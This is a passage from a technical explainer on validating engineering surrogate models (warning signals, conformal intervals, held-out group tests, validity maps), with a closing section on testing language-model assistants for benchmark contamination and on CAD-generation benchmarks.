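The warning signals give the same result for 5 and 15 but differ for the points just beyond the data. None of them uses the surrogate's errors, so they cannot show which boundary is right.

Schultz and colleagues set the limit on $d$ by repeatedly keeping clusters of data out of training, comparing the excluded cases' scores with their prediction errors, and choosing the value that best separated good predictions from bad ones. A prediction counted as good if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. They tried this with four kinds of model on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, making 20 combinations.

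They judged each limit by its *precision*, the share of accepted predictions that are good, and its *recall*, the share of good predictions that it accepts. The harmonic mean of the two was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but a limit can score that high without rejecting anything. If 62% of all predictions are good, accepting every one scores 0.77. In seven of the 20 combinations, the best limit accepted practically everything, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision equal to the share of good predictions in the whole set. Ranking cases by the density score beat chance in all 20 combinations, so the score was informative, but in those seven it was too weak for rejecting predictions to raise the harmonic mean.

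The density score worked much better for groups of cases than for individual ones. When Schultz and colleagues grouped cases by score and calculated each group's average error, the score separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. They caution that choosing the limit on the same groups can make the score look better than it is. The difference between individual and group results is expected, since a single prediction in an unfamiliar region can be right by luck, and averaging removes that luck.

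The lenient definition of "good" is a more serious problem for the carmaker, because a drag surrogate that only just beats guessing the average is useless for choosing between similar shapes. When Schultz and colleagues tightened the error limit to a quarter of the original on the artificial data, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) still had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.73. At a hundredth of the original limit, precision fell to 0.19. Density is much better for identifying gross failures than for separating fair predictions from excellent ones. Schultz and colleagues also warn that density may stop being informative when designs have very many variables.

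Developers have automated the method despite these problems. The models of 33 materials properties in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) label every new prediction as in-domain or out-of-domain.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The signals so far need only the inputs, but an *ensemble* also uses the models. Developers train several surrogates for the same task, with different random starting values or random samples of the training set, and engineers run all of them on the new design. They assume that the predictions will agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data do not.

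Suppose $K$ surrogates make predictions $f_k$ with an average of $\bar f$, and the true value is $y$. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The engineer can calculate the last term, the spread, but not the error of the average, $(\bar f - y)^2$, because that requires the true value $y$. Any error that all the surrogates share is in the term the engineer can't calculate.

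If five surrogates trained on notchbacks predict drag coefficients of 0.229, 0.230, 0.230, 0.230 and 0.231 for a fastback, their standard deviation is 0.0006, but a full simulation might still give 0.260. Such agreement is quite likely because the five share training cars, input variables and usually a network type. If the developers left out an important input, such as the Reynolds number, it is missing from all five surrogates.

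Developers can rescale the spread to match the size of past errors. Schultz and colleagues did this and found that the resulting error bars generally became less accurate as cases became less like the training data.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a type of model that calculates its own uncertainty. Its developers begin by assuming how closely related the performance of two designs is at a given distance $r$. A common choice is

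$$k(r) = s^2 e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the variation in performance, and $\ell$ is the distance over which performance changes noticeably. For a new design, the variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2(x) = s^2 - k_*^T K^{-1} k_*$$

where $k_*$ lists the values of $k$ between the new design and each training example, and $K$ is the table of values between the training examples themselves. (With noisy data, a noise term is added to $K$.) If there is only one training example, at distance $r$, this becomes

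$$\sigma^2 = s^2\left(1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

The standard deviation is $0.47s$ at half the distance $\ell$, $0.80s$ at $\ell$ and $0.99s$ at twice $\ell$.

The measured performance values affect these formulas only through $s$ and $\ell$, which developers choose using those values. The variance is therefore another measure of distance from the training data, converted into units of performance. If drag varies gradually among notchbacks, the fitted $\ell$ will be long, and the calculated uncertainty will stay small even for shapes on which drag changes abruptly. Far from all the data, the standard deviation levels off at $s$, which describes how much familiar designs vary. An unfamiliar design may differ by more than $s$.

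The intervals can be too narrow even on ordinary test cases. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) cites results for ELMO, a Gaussian-process surrogate used in fusion research. Its 95% intervals contained the correct result in only 86% of test cases, a miss rate of 14% instead of the expected 5%.

### Conformal intervals

*Conformal* methods size an interval directly from past errors, without assuming anything about the model. Engineers set aside $n$ cases with known answers that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and calculate the size of the surrogate's error on each. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of new cases, they sort the errors and take the one with rank

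$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.004, every new prediction gets an interval of ±0.004.

The proof relies on ranking the new case's unknown error together with the 99 known ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90%. The surrogate can be of any type or quality, though a poor one gets a wide interval.

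The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that only chance distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases. If the calibration cars are notchbacks and the new car is a fastback, the guarantee no longer holds. The basic method still gives the fastback the same ±0.004 as every other car, so it provides no warning of the change.

Choosing designs by their predictions also breaks exchangeability, even if every shape is in scope. In the earlier screening example, the errors had a standard deviation of 3 units, which gives a 90% interval of about ±4.9 units. Intervals of this width contain the true saving for about 90% of the 1,000 shapes. But the winning shape's predicted saving was too high by 5 units on average, so its interval contains its true saving only about half the time.

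The guarantee also holds only on average across easy and hard cases. Vakhshouri's surrogate predicts how fast instabilities grow in a fusion plasma. When its intervals had the same width for all plasmas, they covered about 95% of the stable cases but only 78% of those with the fastest growth. Calculating the width separately for each range of predicted growth brought coverage to 88–92% in every range. The fast-growing cases then had intervals of ±0.023, more than three times as wide as those near the boundary of stability.

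### Reweighting for a known shift

If engineers know how the mix of new designs differs from the calibration set, they can give more weight to the calibration errors that matter most. The weight of a design is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

which is how common such designs are among the new ones, divided by how common they are in the calibration set. The half-width of the interval is then the smallest error at which the calibration cases with errors no larger hold 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new design itself, whose error is unknown and might be of any size.

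Suppose that half the new cars have shallow rear windows, compared with 20 of the 99 calibration cars. Each shallow-window car then gets a weight of about 2.5, and each of the others about 0.6. A new shallow-window car holds 2.4% of the total weight, and the method works. If only one calibration car had a shallow window, it and each new shallow-window car would get a weight of 49.5. The new car would then hold a third of the total weight, leaving two thirds for the known errors. Because they could never reach 90%, the interval would be infinite.

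An infinite interval is useless as a prediction, but it correctly signals that the calibration set holds almost no evidence about such cars. Reweighting does not add any evidence. It also corrects only for covariate shift, so no weighting of the old errors will reveal extra error on cars simulated with a different solver. Engineers also have to estimate the weights, usually by training a program to tell new designs from old ones, and that program can make mistakes.

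### A trial on fusion plasmas

Vakhshouri's preprint, dated November 2026, tests several of these signals together on a surrogate for tokamaks, machines that confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. The surrogate predicts how fast instabilities grow near the plasma's edge, where the pressure drops steeply. Physics codes need minutes to hours to calculate this for one plasma, while surrogates need milliseconds. Vakhshouri adds a "trust layer" to the surrogate, consisting of conformal intervals, alarms that send doubtful cases to the physics code, and recalibration with a few new simulations. Vakhshouri fixed most of the pass criteria before the tests and reports which ones the method failed.

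The main dataset contains 38,879 simulated plasmas resembling those in JET, a tokamak in England. Vakhshouri trained and calibrated five networks on the 70% of plasmas with the least D-shaped cross-sections and tested them on the remaining 11,664. Coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 90.1% to 85.3%. Reweighting did not help because it returned infinite intervals for 99.7% of the new cases. In a milder test, where the old and new shapes overlapped, reweighting raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1% but returned infinite intervals for 7.7% of cases.

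Recalibration discards the old errors and sizes the interval from a few simulations of the new shapes.

| New simulations | Average coverage | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 |

With ten simulations, the rule selects the largest of the ten errors, so one bad case makes every interval wide. With 30, it selects the 28th smallest error, and the interval is already close to its final width. In the worst 5% of random draws of 30 cases, however, coverage was 82% or less, about what chance alone would produce with so few errors. The 30 cases also have to be a random sample, because cases selected by an alarm aren't typical of the new designs and can't be used to calibrate the interval. Recalibration makes the error bars reflect the size of the actual errors, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

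Vakhshouri used two alarms, each set to go off for about 1% of familiar cases. One was the spread of the five networks. The other was the Mahalanobis distance $D$, which is leverage in another form:

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{D^2}{n-1}$$

The spread flagged only 2% of the new shapes, but 92% of the cases it flagged lay outside their intervals. The distance flagged 22%. At least one of the two alarms flagged 22.7% of cases. With those sent to the physics code, the intervals covered 92.5% of the rest. Vakhshouri had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the other results.

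On data from real machines, the ensemble detected a shift from the training data that a range check would have missed. For a plasma from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, every overall quantity, such as field and current, was within the training range, but the five networks disagreed by almost twice the permitted amount. The plasma's pressure was more concentrated at the centre than in any typical training case. No correct growth rate was available to compare with the prediction, so the test shows that the shift was real but not how large the error was.

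A second surrogate, trained on a different physics code, failed more clearly. It predicted a growth rate of 0.11 for a JET plasma, while the code gave 1.81. The ensemble alarm flagged this case and the cases from two other machines absent from training, and passed three plasmas that had been in the training set. The distance alarm flagged all six, because the surrogate had been trained on essentially one plasma shape and any other shape measured as far from the training data. As Vakhshouri says, six cases demonstrate the alarms but do not establish a rate.

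The preprint's only author works at a company developing the surrogate, and it compares predictions with physics codes, not experiments. The shift in the main test was also mild, raising the average error by about 28%. Elrefaie and colleagues' surrogate had more than three times its usual error on unseen fastbacks, so a carmaker shouldn't expect coverage to fall by only five percentage points when it changes the body style.

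### Judging a signal by what it accepts and rejects

To test a signal, engineers need designs with known answers. They accept the designs whose signal is below some limit, then calculate the error among the accepted designs and the share accepted. They repeat this for many limits. Statisticians call this filtering selective prediction, and chemists use the same comparison. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* compares several domain methods by how much accuracy improves when they remove chemicals and what percentage remains. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* examines precision at different limits on a molecule's average similarity to its three nearest training examples.

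Suppose the carmaker has simulated 200 test cars, and the surrogate's error is below 2% for 160 of them. A hypothetical warning signal might perform as follows.

| Cars accepted | Accepted cars with errors above 2% | Share of accepted cars | Good predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 0 |
| 160 | 16 | 10% | 16 |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 65 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 111 |

If the signal were worthless, the third column would stay at about 20% however few cars the engineers accepted. The signal is useful, but cutting the failure rate from 10% to 5% means rejecting another 49 good predictions. Schultz and colleagues found the same trade-off in data on how atoms diffuse through metals. When they required 95% of the accepted materials to be chemically similar to the training set, the density limit rejected 80% of the similar ones.

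Before the fusion alarms were used to filter cases, 14.7% of the new plasmas lay outside their intervals. After filtering, 77.3% of the plasmas remained, and 7.5% of those lay outside, or 5.8% of the original total. The alarms therefore flagged about 60% of the plasmas outside their intervals, whereas flagging the same number at random would have found 23%. About 60% of the flagged plasmas were actually inside their intervals.

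A warning signal that works well on one test set may not work well on another. If all 200 test cars are notchbacks, the table doesn't show how well the signal sorts fastbacks. In the droplet-device study mentioned earlier, no signal computed from the inputs alone identified the cases where the surrogate failed.

The number of good predictions rejected also doesn't show which designs they were for. The best shape may be an unfamiliar one, as in the screening example, so the carmaker should separately count the rejections among its most promising test cars. A false alarm adds 20 hours of computing if the engineers simulate the flagged shape, but if they discard it, they may lose the best of the 1,000 shapes.

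## Mapping limits by testing on unfamiliar designs

Engineers can measure a tool's error on unfamiliar designs by keeping a whole family of designs, called a *held-out group*, out of training and then testing the tool on it. Unlike a warning signal, this test needs designs with known answers, but it gives the actual size of the error.

### Why random splits give optimistic scores

Engineering datasets contain many near-copies, because engineers simulate a car body, move its spoiler by a few millimetres and simulate it again. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper on a materials-software company's platform, describes the same habit in materials research, where scientists measure many small variations around a few successful materials. A random split puts variants of the same design in both the training and test sets. If each car in a dataset has nine close variants and developers put a random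 fifth of the cars in the test set, the chance that a given test car has no close variant in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. A surrogate can then score well by giving each test car roughly the drag of its nearest variant in the training set.

The droplet-device study, *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, measured this overlap in a published dataset. After a random split, 99.5% of the device shapes in the test set also appeared in the training set, and the mean percentage error in predicted droplet diameter was 5.3%. When the split kept all measurements from each device shape together, the error rose to 11.7%.

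### Choosing the groups to hold out

Developers label every example by group, train the model on all groups but one, and measure its error on the group they left out. They repeat this for each group and should report the errors separately, because an average can hide the worst one. The groups should be based on the kind of design change that users expect to make.

| Expected change | Group to hold out |
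|---|---|
| A new design family | Every fastback |
| A new device or product | Every variant of one base car, or every measurement from one device |
| Another laboratory or solver | Everything from one wind tunnel or simulation campaign |
| A wider operating range | Every case above a chosen speed |

If the groups are too narrow, related measurements end up in both the training and test sets again. In the droplet data, the error fell from 11.7% to 10.2% when the rule grouped measurements only if they matched in both device shape and the fluids' viscosity ratio. The same device could then appear in training with one fluid and in the test with another.

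Developers normally train the finished surrogate on every group. An error of 8% on held-out fastbacks is therefore an estimate of its error on the next unfamiliar body style. The finished surrogate should do better on fastbacks, because its training set includes them.

*Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (Meredig, Antono and colleagues, 2018) introduced leave-one-cluster-out testing for datasets that have no natural labels. A clustering program sorts similar examples into groups. The usual method, K-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups settle. Developers then hold out each cluster in turn. Meredig and colleagues concluded that the usual scores overestimate models' performance in the search for new materials, and that actual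 performance depends strongly on the problem, the sampling of the data and the amount of extrapolation.

*Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022) compared holding out whole clusters of materials with ordinary cross-validation, in which each random part of the data serves once as the test set. The model sorted materials into three classes by the temperature below which they superconduct. Its accuracy varied much more when a whole cluster was held out, depending on which cluster was missing.

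The clusters are partly arbitrary. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) points out that they change with the variables used to describe each material, and that K-means can give different clusters each time it runs. Cluster sizes can also differ by several orders of magnitude. If one of ten clusters contains 90% of the materials, holding it out leaves only 10% of the data for training, so a poor score may simply reflect too few examples. The *CarBench* test on unseen body styles had a milder form of this problem. *Clustering Superconductors Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2022) also found that some materials belong to several groups. A carmaker that already knows which cars are fastbacks should use that label, and use clustering only for archives without one.

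Developers can also group examples by performance. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes a method by Xiong and colleagues that trains on one part of the target property's range and tests on another. A carmaker seeking low drag could, for example, train on cars with drag coefficients above 0.22 and test on those below. *The Materials Simulation Toolkit for Machine Learning (MAST-ML)* (2019) describes software that automates several kinds of split, including by labelled group, cluster and similar chemical composition.

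### Testing one axis at a time

To find where a surrogate starts to fail, developers can train it on the lower values of one variable and test it on the next value up. Pedersen, Ramalho and Andrijauskas (2026) did this in *How Far Does a Random Forest Generalize from a 54-Run LAMMPS+SPICA Benchmark?* with a surrogate that predicts how long a molecular simulation takes on a computing cluster. That time depends on how the user divides the work among machines, processes and threads (parallel streams of work within a process). They scored the surrogate by whether it picked the fastest of the held-out set-ups.

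When trained on data from smaller numbers of processes, the surrogate was right in 93–100% of trials at 32, 64 and 128 processes, but in only 22% at 256, the first number too large for one machine. With threads, it was always right at two and four per process and always wrong at eight. Pedersen and colleagues attribute these failures to hardware boundaries and describe the result as a map of where users can trust the surrogate.

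Their timing data also suggest a simpler explanation for the thread results. With one, two or four threads, the fastest set-up used a single machine, while with eight threads it used eight machines. The rule "always use one machine" would therefore have scored the same as the surrogate. Developers should compare a surrogate with such a rule before concluding that it generalises within a regime. The study is small, with 54 runs of 18 set-ups, and the trials share much of their training data.

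The carmaker could train the surrogate on cars with rear windows at 20–25°, test it on 25–30°, then add those cars to the training data and test on 30–35°. A sudden rise in error would suggest a change in the airflow and a sensible place to limit the surrogate's use. Varying only the window angle does not test combinations of features, so the shallow window with the long boot lid needs its own test.

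### Sealed labels

A held-out group stops being a fair test once developers adjust the model after seeing its errors on that group. To prevent this, one person or program can remove the known answers before anyone analyses the data. The developers then finalise the model, its predictions and the pass mark, and record a digital fingerprint of each file so that later changes are detectable. They open the answers only once, after completing these steps.

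*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* reports two such tests on public data. In one, its author, Zhiyuan Zhang, trained a surrogate on droplets made with several surfactants (detergent-like additives) and sealed all 87 measurements for another, TX100, for the test. The surrogate needed an error below 11.4% to pass, but its error was 19.8%, even though every sealed case lay within the training range on every input. The recorded inputs left out properties that probably matter, such as how quickly the surfactant reaches the droplet's surface. When Zhang opened the sealed data, the program crashed while saving the results. He recomputed them without changing the predictions and disclosed the incident.

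An ordinary held-out-group test on TX100 later gave almost the same error, 20.8%, so sealing did not uncover a larger failure. It did rule out that anyone had tuned the model to the held-out data.

For the other test, Zhang trained a surrogate on data from a laboratory in Latina on liposomes, which are tiny fat-based capsules, and kept 57 measurements from a laboratory in Rome sealed as test data. The error on the Rome data was 240%, compared with 39% in grouped tests on the Latina data, and 22 of the predicted diameters were negative. After unsealing the Rome data, Zhang refitted the model to the logarithm of the size, which makes negative predictions impossible. The Rome error fell to 43% and the Latina error to 17%. Most of the failure therefore came from a poor modelling choice that developers could have found using the Latina data alone. The remaining gap may not be due only to the change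 of laboratory, because every Rome sample used a buffer solution that was rare in the Latina data.

### The droplet study's main results

Zhang's single-author preprint, dated 26 October 2026, reanalyses six public tables of measurements and includes no new laboratory work. It starts from DAFD 3.0, a published design tool that predicts droplet size from a device's shape and the flow through it. Zhang rebuilt the tool's model, a large set of decision trees, from the published description. On 15 random splits of 868 measurements, the rebuilt model's error was 5.3%, close to the published 5.4%.

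The error was 11.0% on 64 measurements from four outside sources. Intervals designed to cover 90% of cases covered 91% of the random test cases but only 55% of the outside ones. In a further analysis, Zhang sized the intervals from errors on held-out device shapes, which raised outside coverage from 52% to 85%. But the average interval grew from 34 to 90 micrometres, wider than most droplets in the dataset.

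The loss of accuracy depended on what had changed. In two other droplet tables, the error on an unseen fluid was 1.3 and 1.9 times the error in grouped tests on the development data. On an unseen device, where the fluids were also new, it was about five times the grouped error in both tables. For lipid nanoparticles, the error on unseen groups was no larger than the grouped error, which was already 41% because the data came from many different papers. Zhang had predicted a ratio between 2.2 and 3.0 before downloading these tables, and none of the three supported it. An engineer therefore can't estimate the error on an unfamiliar design by multiplying a random-split error by a standard safety factor.

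Random splits also ranked models poorly. On the surfactant data, a Gaussian process had the lowest error of six models on random splits, at 3.7%, but its error rose to 16.6% on held-out surfactants. A random forest's error rose from 5.3% to 9.1%, making it the most accurate of the six on held-out surfactants.

Zhang found no input-only signal that could certify individual designs, though such signals can still reveal that a whole batch is unfamiliar. A limit on distance to the nearest training examples kept 26 of the 64 outside measurements, and the model predicted 92% of these to within 10 micrometres, compared with 59% of all 64. But the limit kept every measurement from two of the sources and rejected every one from the other two, so it separated sources rather than individual designs. The size of the device's channel sorted the cases by percentage error better than any of the distance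 signals, partly because the same error in micrometres is a larger percentage of a small droplet.

Zhang then held out each of 107 groups in turn to test how many new measurements a surrogate needs to be usable there. The method trains extra decision trees on up to 20 randomly chosen measurements from the held-out group to correct the old surrogate's predictions. Zhang counted a surrogate as usable if its error on the rest of the group was at most 1.25 times its grouped error on the old data.

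| What was new | Groups | Usable within 20 measurements, lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 33 | 94% | 27% |
| Laboratory or source paper | 29 | 90% | 90% |
| Composition | 11 | 91% | 91% |
| Device | 30 | 40% | 40% |
| All groups, including four others | 107 | 76% | 55% |

The two readings differ in their treatment of measurement noise. When experimenters repeat a measurement with the same inputs, the results vary, and under Zhang's protocol no method should get credit for an error smaller than this variation. The main analysis did not apply this rule. Applying it disqualifies 22 groups, all in chemistry. The strict figure is also uncertain, because the noise estimates for those groups come from only three or four sets of repeated measurements per table.

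Even the lenient figures should be read with caution. Many groups were usable after a single measurement because the old surrogate's error was already near the limit. The limit also varied greatly between groups. For a typical chemistry group, the grouped error was about 26%, so an error of 32% still counted as usable. For most device groups, the limit was around 7%, which partly explains their low success rate. A carmaker needs a limit based on the decision it has to make.

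### Drawing a validity map

A *validity map* divides a tool's possible uses into cells and records which cells are supported by checks. Held-out-group tests suggest where to draw the boundaries. The checks then run the finished tool on designs that its developers have not used for training or tuning.

1. Choose the axes along which accuracy is likely to change, such as body style and speed.
2. Divide each axis into ranges, with boundaries at known changes in the physics.
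3. Set an error limit from the decision that the tool will inform.
4. In each cell, pick designs at random from those likely to occur there, and run reference evaluations on them.
5. Mark the cell trusted if it passes, untrusted if it fails and untested if it has had too few checks.

The error limit is half the margin the carmaker uses to discard shapes. Suppose it discards a shape when its predicted drag coefficient is more than 0.020 above the lowest prediction. If each prediction is within 0.010 of the simulation, the two errors together can account for at most 0.020 of that gap, so a discarded shape cannot have lower simulated drag than the shape with the lowest prediction.

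A narrower margin would remove more shapes but require more accurate predictions. In the earlier screening example, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.003, a margin of 0.020 would remove about two fifths of the shapes. A margin of 0.010 would remove about 94%, but about one prediction in ten would then exceed the error limit of 0.005.

The number of checks follows from a short calculation. If a share $p$ of the designs in a cell break the error limit, the chance that $n$ random checks all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after $n$ checks without a failure:

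$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 30 checks, $p$ is 9.5%, so the failure rate is below about 10%. Lower limits quickly become expensive.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free checks per cell | Checks for nine cells | Computing at 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 30 | 270 | 5,400 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 531 | 10,620 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2,691 | 53,820 hours |

A nine-cell map at the 1% level would take more computing than simulating all 1,000 shapes at one speed, so it makes no sense for this project.

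Suppose the training simulations all used notchbacks at 30 metres per second, and the carmaker maps a grid of three body styles and three speed ranges. The engineers stop testing a cell after its first failure, because a cell with any failure isn't trusted. The results below are invented.

| Body style | 15–25 m/s | 25–35 m/s | 35–45 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | Trusted (0 failures in 30) | Trusted (0 in 30) | Untrusted (1 in 17) |
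| Estateback | Untrusted (1 in 5) | Untrusted (1 in 8) | Untested |
| Fastback | Untrusted (1 in 2) | Untrusted (1 in 3) | Untested |

This map took 95 simulations instead of 270. The surrogate's predictions may still be right for many shapes in the untrusted cells, but the carmaker should not discard any shape in an untrusted or untested cell on those predictions alone. If the carmaker is screening at only one speed, it can leave out two columns and needs at most 90 simulations.

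The engineers must set the pass rule before they start. If they want to allow one failure, they need 46 checks to rule out a failure rate of 10%. They can't run 30, see a failure and then decide to continue to 46, because that gives a poor cell a second chance to pass.

### Objections to the map

The surrogate's accuracy can vary within a cell. If it fails on every notchback with a shallow window and a long boot lid, and these make up 5% of the cell, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that 30 random checks will miss them all. Smaller cells would help, but dividing each of four axes into three ranges gives 81 cells, which would need 2,430 checks at 30 per cell. It is more practical to split a cell only where there is a physical reason to expect a change, and to use the warning signals to look for unusual designs inside it.

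The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately. If all nine cells had a true failure rate of 9.5%, the chance that at least one passed would be 37%. About 50 checks per cell would keep the risk of wrongly trusting at least one cell near 5%.

A more serious objection is that the chosen groups may not resemble future designs. In the two droplet tables where an unseen device raised the error about fivefold, Zhang had also held out groups within the development data. The errors on those groups were no higher than the ordinary grouped error, so they gave no indication of the increase on the new device. Testing on known groups is evidence about a new group only if the new group differs from them in ways similar to how they differ from one another. A carmaker that has mapped three conventional body styles still has no evidence about a car with covered wheels, and should add a row for it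 marked as untested.

The calculation also assumes that designs are picked at random, but a search tends to pick those the surrogate overrates. If 600 of the 1,000 shapes are notchbacks in a trusted cell, up to 57 of them could still have errors above the limit, and these are likely to be overrepresented on the shortlist. The carmaker can use the map to decide which shapes to discard, but it still needs to simulate the finalists.

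The map describes one version of the surrogate and is no longer valid once developers retrain the surrogate. Retraining can reduce accuracy in cells that used to pass, as Nerrise and colleagues found when they fine-tuned surrogates on new cars. Changing the solver or its settings also invalidates the map, because the old checks no longer represent the reference evaluation.

If the carmaker keeps its 270 check simulations out of training, it can use them all to test a retrained surrogate. This would take under two minutes if the surrogate ran as fast as Liu and colleagues' did. Adding the simulations to the training set would probably improve the surrogate, but they could then no longer serve as checks. Reusing the checks also makes them less reliable, because each new version is another chance for an unsuitable surrogate to pass by luck. If developers try 20 unsuitable versions, each with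 an independent 5% chance of passing a cell by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Real versions share many errors, so the risk is usually smaller, but the carmaker should still reserve some simulations for testing only the version it intends to use.

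## Language-model assistants with undisclosed training data

The methods described so far require a tool's training examples, or at least knowledge of which designs they contain. A carmaker that uses a language-model assistant to model a bracket, check a design against a rule book or set up a flow simulation usually has neither.

### Why engineers cannot calculate a distance

A nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a new design is from the closest training examples, so engineers can't calculate it without those examples. Even a full copy of the data would be of limited help, because developers train language models on trillions of words and similar texts can describe very different engineering problems. A request to size a drive shaft for 200 newton-metres differs from one for 2,000 by only a comma and a zero, while the same request in German shares almost no words with the English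 version. An assistant with web search can also find examples that were never in its training data.

Undisclosed training data also make test scores hard to interpret. A benchmark, a shared set of test problems, is *contaminated* for a model if the model's training data included the problems or their answers. A high score may then reflect memory. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) acknowledge in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* that undisclosed training data limit what they can claim about contamination of their own benchmark.

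Researchers can look for traces of memorised text in some models. A language model works through text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, took the correct solutions to benchmark problems and calculated the Min-K score:

$$\text{Min-K} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

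Here $M$ is the set of the least likely K% of the solution's tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each of them given the preceding tokens. Suppose a solution has ten tokens and K is 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the score is −3.8. If they have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, it is −0.7. When even the least likely tokens have high probabilities, the solution was probably in the model's training data.

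Ghorab and colleagues ran this calculation with 11 models from late 2024 on two hardware-code benchmarks, their own and the older RTLLM. Scores were consistently higher for RTLLM. They excluded very long solutions to make the comparison fairer, but RTLLM's problems are also simpler, and simple code is easier to predict even for a model that has never seen it. In *VeriContaminated*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) applied Min-K and a second detection method to RTLLM and another older benchmark, VerilogEval, and concluded that contamination is a critical concern. Engineers can rarely check a commercial assistant this way, because the methods require the model's probabilities for user-supplied text.

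### Tests that replace distance

Engineers who cannot measure how far a task is from an assistant's training data can still measure the assistant's performance separately for each type of task, much as they would for each kind of design in a validity map. The test problems should be ones the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

The safest source of test problems is a *private test set*, made from projects that the company has never published. Benchmark developers get similar protection by writing new problems, but it weakens once they publish them. Ghorab and colleagues instead plan to keep adding new chip designs to their benchmark from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that accepts circuits from the public and manufactures them two to five times a year. A carmaker can use its own past projects if its contract stops the assistant's developer from training on them.

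Engineers can also *alter a known problem*. Suppose a textbook asks how far the free end of a beam moves when a force $F$ acts on that end and the other end is fixed. The answer is

$$\frac{FL^3}{3EI}$$

where $L$ is the beam's length, $E$ the stiffness of its material and $I$ a property of its cross-section. Changing the numbers or the wording leaves the method the same, so a much lower score on the reworded problem suggests that the assistant had memorised the original. Moving the force to the middle of the beam changes the answer to $5FL^3/48EI$. An assistant that repeats the textbook formula will now give a result 3.2 times too large.

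Rare formats and languages test how much an assistant depends on having many examples in its training data. *Arch* (2026) describes a new hardware design language and a trial of it on 287 existing benchmark problems. A model released before the language existed can have had little or no training data written in it. However, comparing the model's results in the new language with its results in an established one would not isolate the effect of missing examples, because the new language was designed to suit AI models.

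*Repeated runs* are necessary because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If it passes half of all attempts, it may be solving the same half of the tasks every time, or it may have an even chance on every task. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, distinguish these cases by running each task three times and calculating

$$\frac{\text{tasks passed in all three runs}}{\text{tasks passed in at least one run}}$$

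The ratio is 1 for the assistant that always solves the same half of the tasks, and 0.125 / 0.875, or 0.14, for the one with an even chance on every task. OpenAI's o3, the model with the highest pass rate in the 2025 tests, had a ratio of 0.61, so it failed at least once on 39% of the tasks that it could solve. Runs that agree can still be wrong, because they can all share an error, as can an ensemble of surrogates trained on the same cars.

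### Generating computer-aided-design models

A computer-aided-design (CAD) model is a digital description of a part's shape. In a *parametric* CAD model, the shape depends on named dimensions and a sequence of modelling steps, so when an engineer changes a dimension, the software updates the rest. *BenchCAD* (2026) tests language models on 17,900 CAD programs from 106 families of industrial parts and finds that the language models are still limited in recognising local details, choosing modelling operations and editing accurately.

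Chen and colleagues, who work at the company gNucleus AI, tested newer models on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. They tested *agents*, which are language models connected to software that lets them run programs and revise their work. Each output receives a score $g$ for how closely its geometry matches a reference part and a score $s$ for how many of the specified dimensions are correct. The two combine into

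$$r = \frac{2gs}{g+s}$$

which is zero if either score is zero. The scoring is strict. A volume error of 1% removes all credit for volume, and ten wrong or missing dimensions reduce $s$ to zero, even if the part has 86.

| Task | Number of tasks | Best average score, September 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a part from text | 30 | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Create a part from text, then an edited version | 30 | 44.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
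| Reconstruct a part from a drawing | 40 | 84.7% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| All tasks | 100 | 61.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

These figures are average partial credit, not the share of parts that were correct. Across all 13 combinations of model and agent software, 30% of attempts scored zero, and only 15 of the 100 tasks had any perfect scores.

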